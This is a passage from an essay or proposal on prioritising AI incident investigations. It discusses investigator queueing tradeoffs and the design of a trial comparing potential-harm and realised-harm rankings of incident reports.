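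For harms like these, Gomez and colleagues propose setting a tolerance, as banks do for fraud, and escalating when the rate changes abnormally. A rise from 0.07% to 0.10% would mean roughly 210,000 more people a week. A developer would notice that increase in its statistics long before it became apparent from incident reports.

#### Separate queues

An office can avoid much of the conflict by reserving some investigators for possible disasters, some for common harms and an analyst for trends across the population, instead of ranking everything together. A frightening near miss would then not displace work on the benefits system.

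Reserving investigators for one kind of case makes all cases wait longer on average. Suppose an office has two investigators who each finish an average of one case a week, and 1.6 new cases arrive each week, half of them possible disasters and half common harms. In the standard queueing model, with random arrivals and cases of varying length, the average wait before anyone starts on a case is about 1.8 weeks if the investigators share a single queue. If each investigator takes only one kind of case, the average wait rises to four weeks, because one of them is sometimes idle while cases pile up for the other.

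The idle investigator could help with the other queue, but might then be busy when an urgent case arrives. Managers would also be tempted to make the move permanent, since the queue for rare disasters may be empty for months while the other always has cases. Somebody still has to decide how many people each queue gets, which means judging how much rare and common harms matter. The office can at least make that judgement openly once a year, instead of making it again in every score.

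### A feasible trial

A trial of tail weighting has to measure something earlier than catastrophes, such as whether investigations lead to repairs that work, because catastrophes are too rare. If one developer in 100 had a catastrophe each year, a trial would need about 4,700 developers in each group, far more than exist, to have an 80% chance of detecting within a year that tail weighting had halved the rate.

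A study could start with 1,000 existing reports. The MIT tracker held 1,498 incidents in June 2026, with separate ratings of direct, indirect and inferred severity (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026, *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*). Because public collections contain few near misses, developers would have to contribute some confidentially. The researchers would then cut each report down to what people knew in the first few days, so that later news coverage couldn't influence the scores.

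One group of scorers would rank the reports by realised harm and another by potential harm, using tenfold bands and a short written scenario for each high score. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) is a modest precedent, as it coded 1,331 incidents involving children and flagged a plausible worst case when reports couldn't confirm the harm. Each group should have at least five people, the number Mengesha and colleagues recommend for checking agreement when people classify incidents.

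The scorers may well disagree about potential harm. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 chatbot responses to invented messages about mental health problems. Their agreement ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 on a standard measure where 1 is perfect, and they disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. Interviews suggested that they held different clinical philosophies, so more training might not have helped. If the trial's scorers disagree this much, that result alone will reveal a serious problem.

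Language models would be cheaper and more consistent scorers than people, but they can make the same mistakes repeatedly. In *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026), three models graded the severity of agents' actions and agreed closely with one another and with the correct grades. Yet all three missed every case in which a later step had made an attack worse, and they also mistook some harmless actions for attacks. A score of potential harm is supposed to capture escalation, so people should do the scoring in the trial, and models should score separately for comparison.

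Investigators would then spend three days on each of the top 100 reports from each list, and on each of 50 chosen at random from the rest. They wouldn't know which list a report came from. This would be at most 250 investigations, or about three and a half years of work for one person, which a government institute could fund.

The researchers should fix the outcomes in advance:

- **Main outcome.** Within six months, the developer has made a change, and the failure no longer occurs when independent testers replay the event in several variations.
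- **Wider use.** Another developer finds the same weakness in its own system.
- **False alarms.** The investigators find no credible route to serious harm.
- **Neglected harm.** The reports that each list left out describe continuing harm to people, and the researchers record how much.

Potential harm can't be the main outcome, because the list ranked by it would win automatically. Public responses wouldn't work well either, because a trial would need about 435 reports in each group to detect a doubling of the 5% response rate that Richards and colleagues found. If the outcome were a working repair, and 30% of investigations from one list and 50% from the other led to one, about 93 in each group would be enough. Reports on both lists can't show a difference between them, so the researchers should extend both lists if the overlap is large.

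They should also publish beforehand which results would count against tail weighting. One is that the tail-weighted list produces no more working repairs than the list ranked by realised harm. Another is that it does no better than the random sample, which would suggest that the ranking adds nothing to the benefit of investigating incidents.

All these reports already exist, so a second stage would have to test whether the form changes what teams record. Developers could randomly choose half of their teams to use a form with a question about the worst likely outcome, while the other half kept the old form. After six months, the researchers would compare the number of near misses each half reported with the number found in an independent search of the logs. The search is essential, since a team with the new form might report more near misses simply because it had more.
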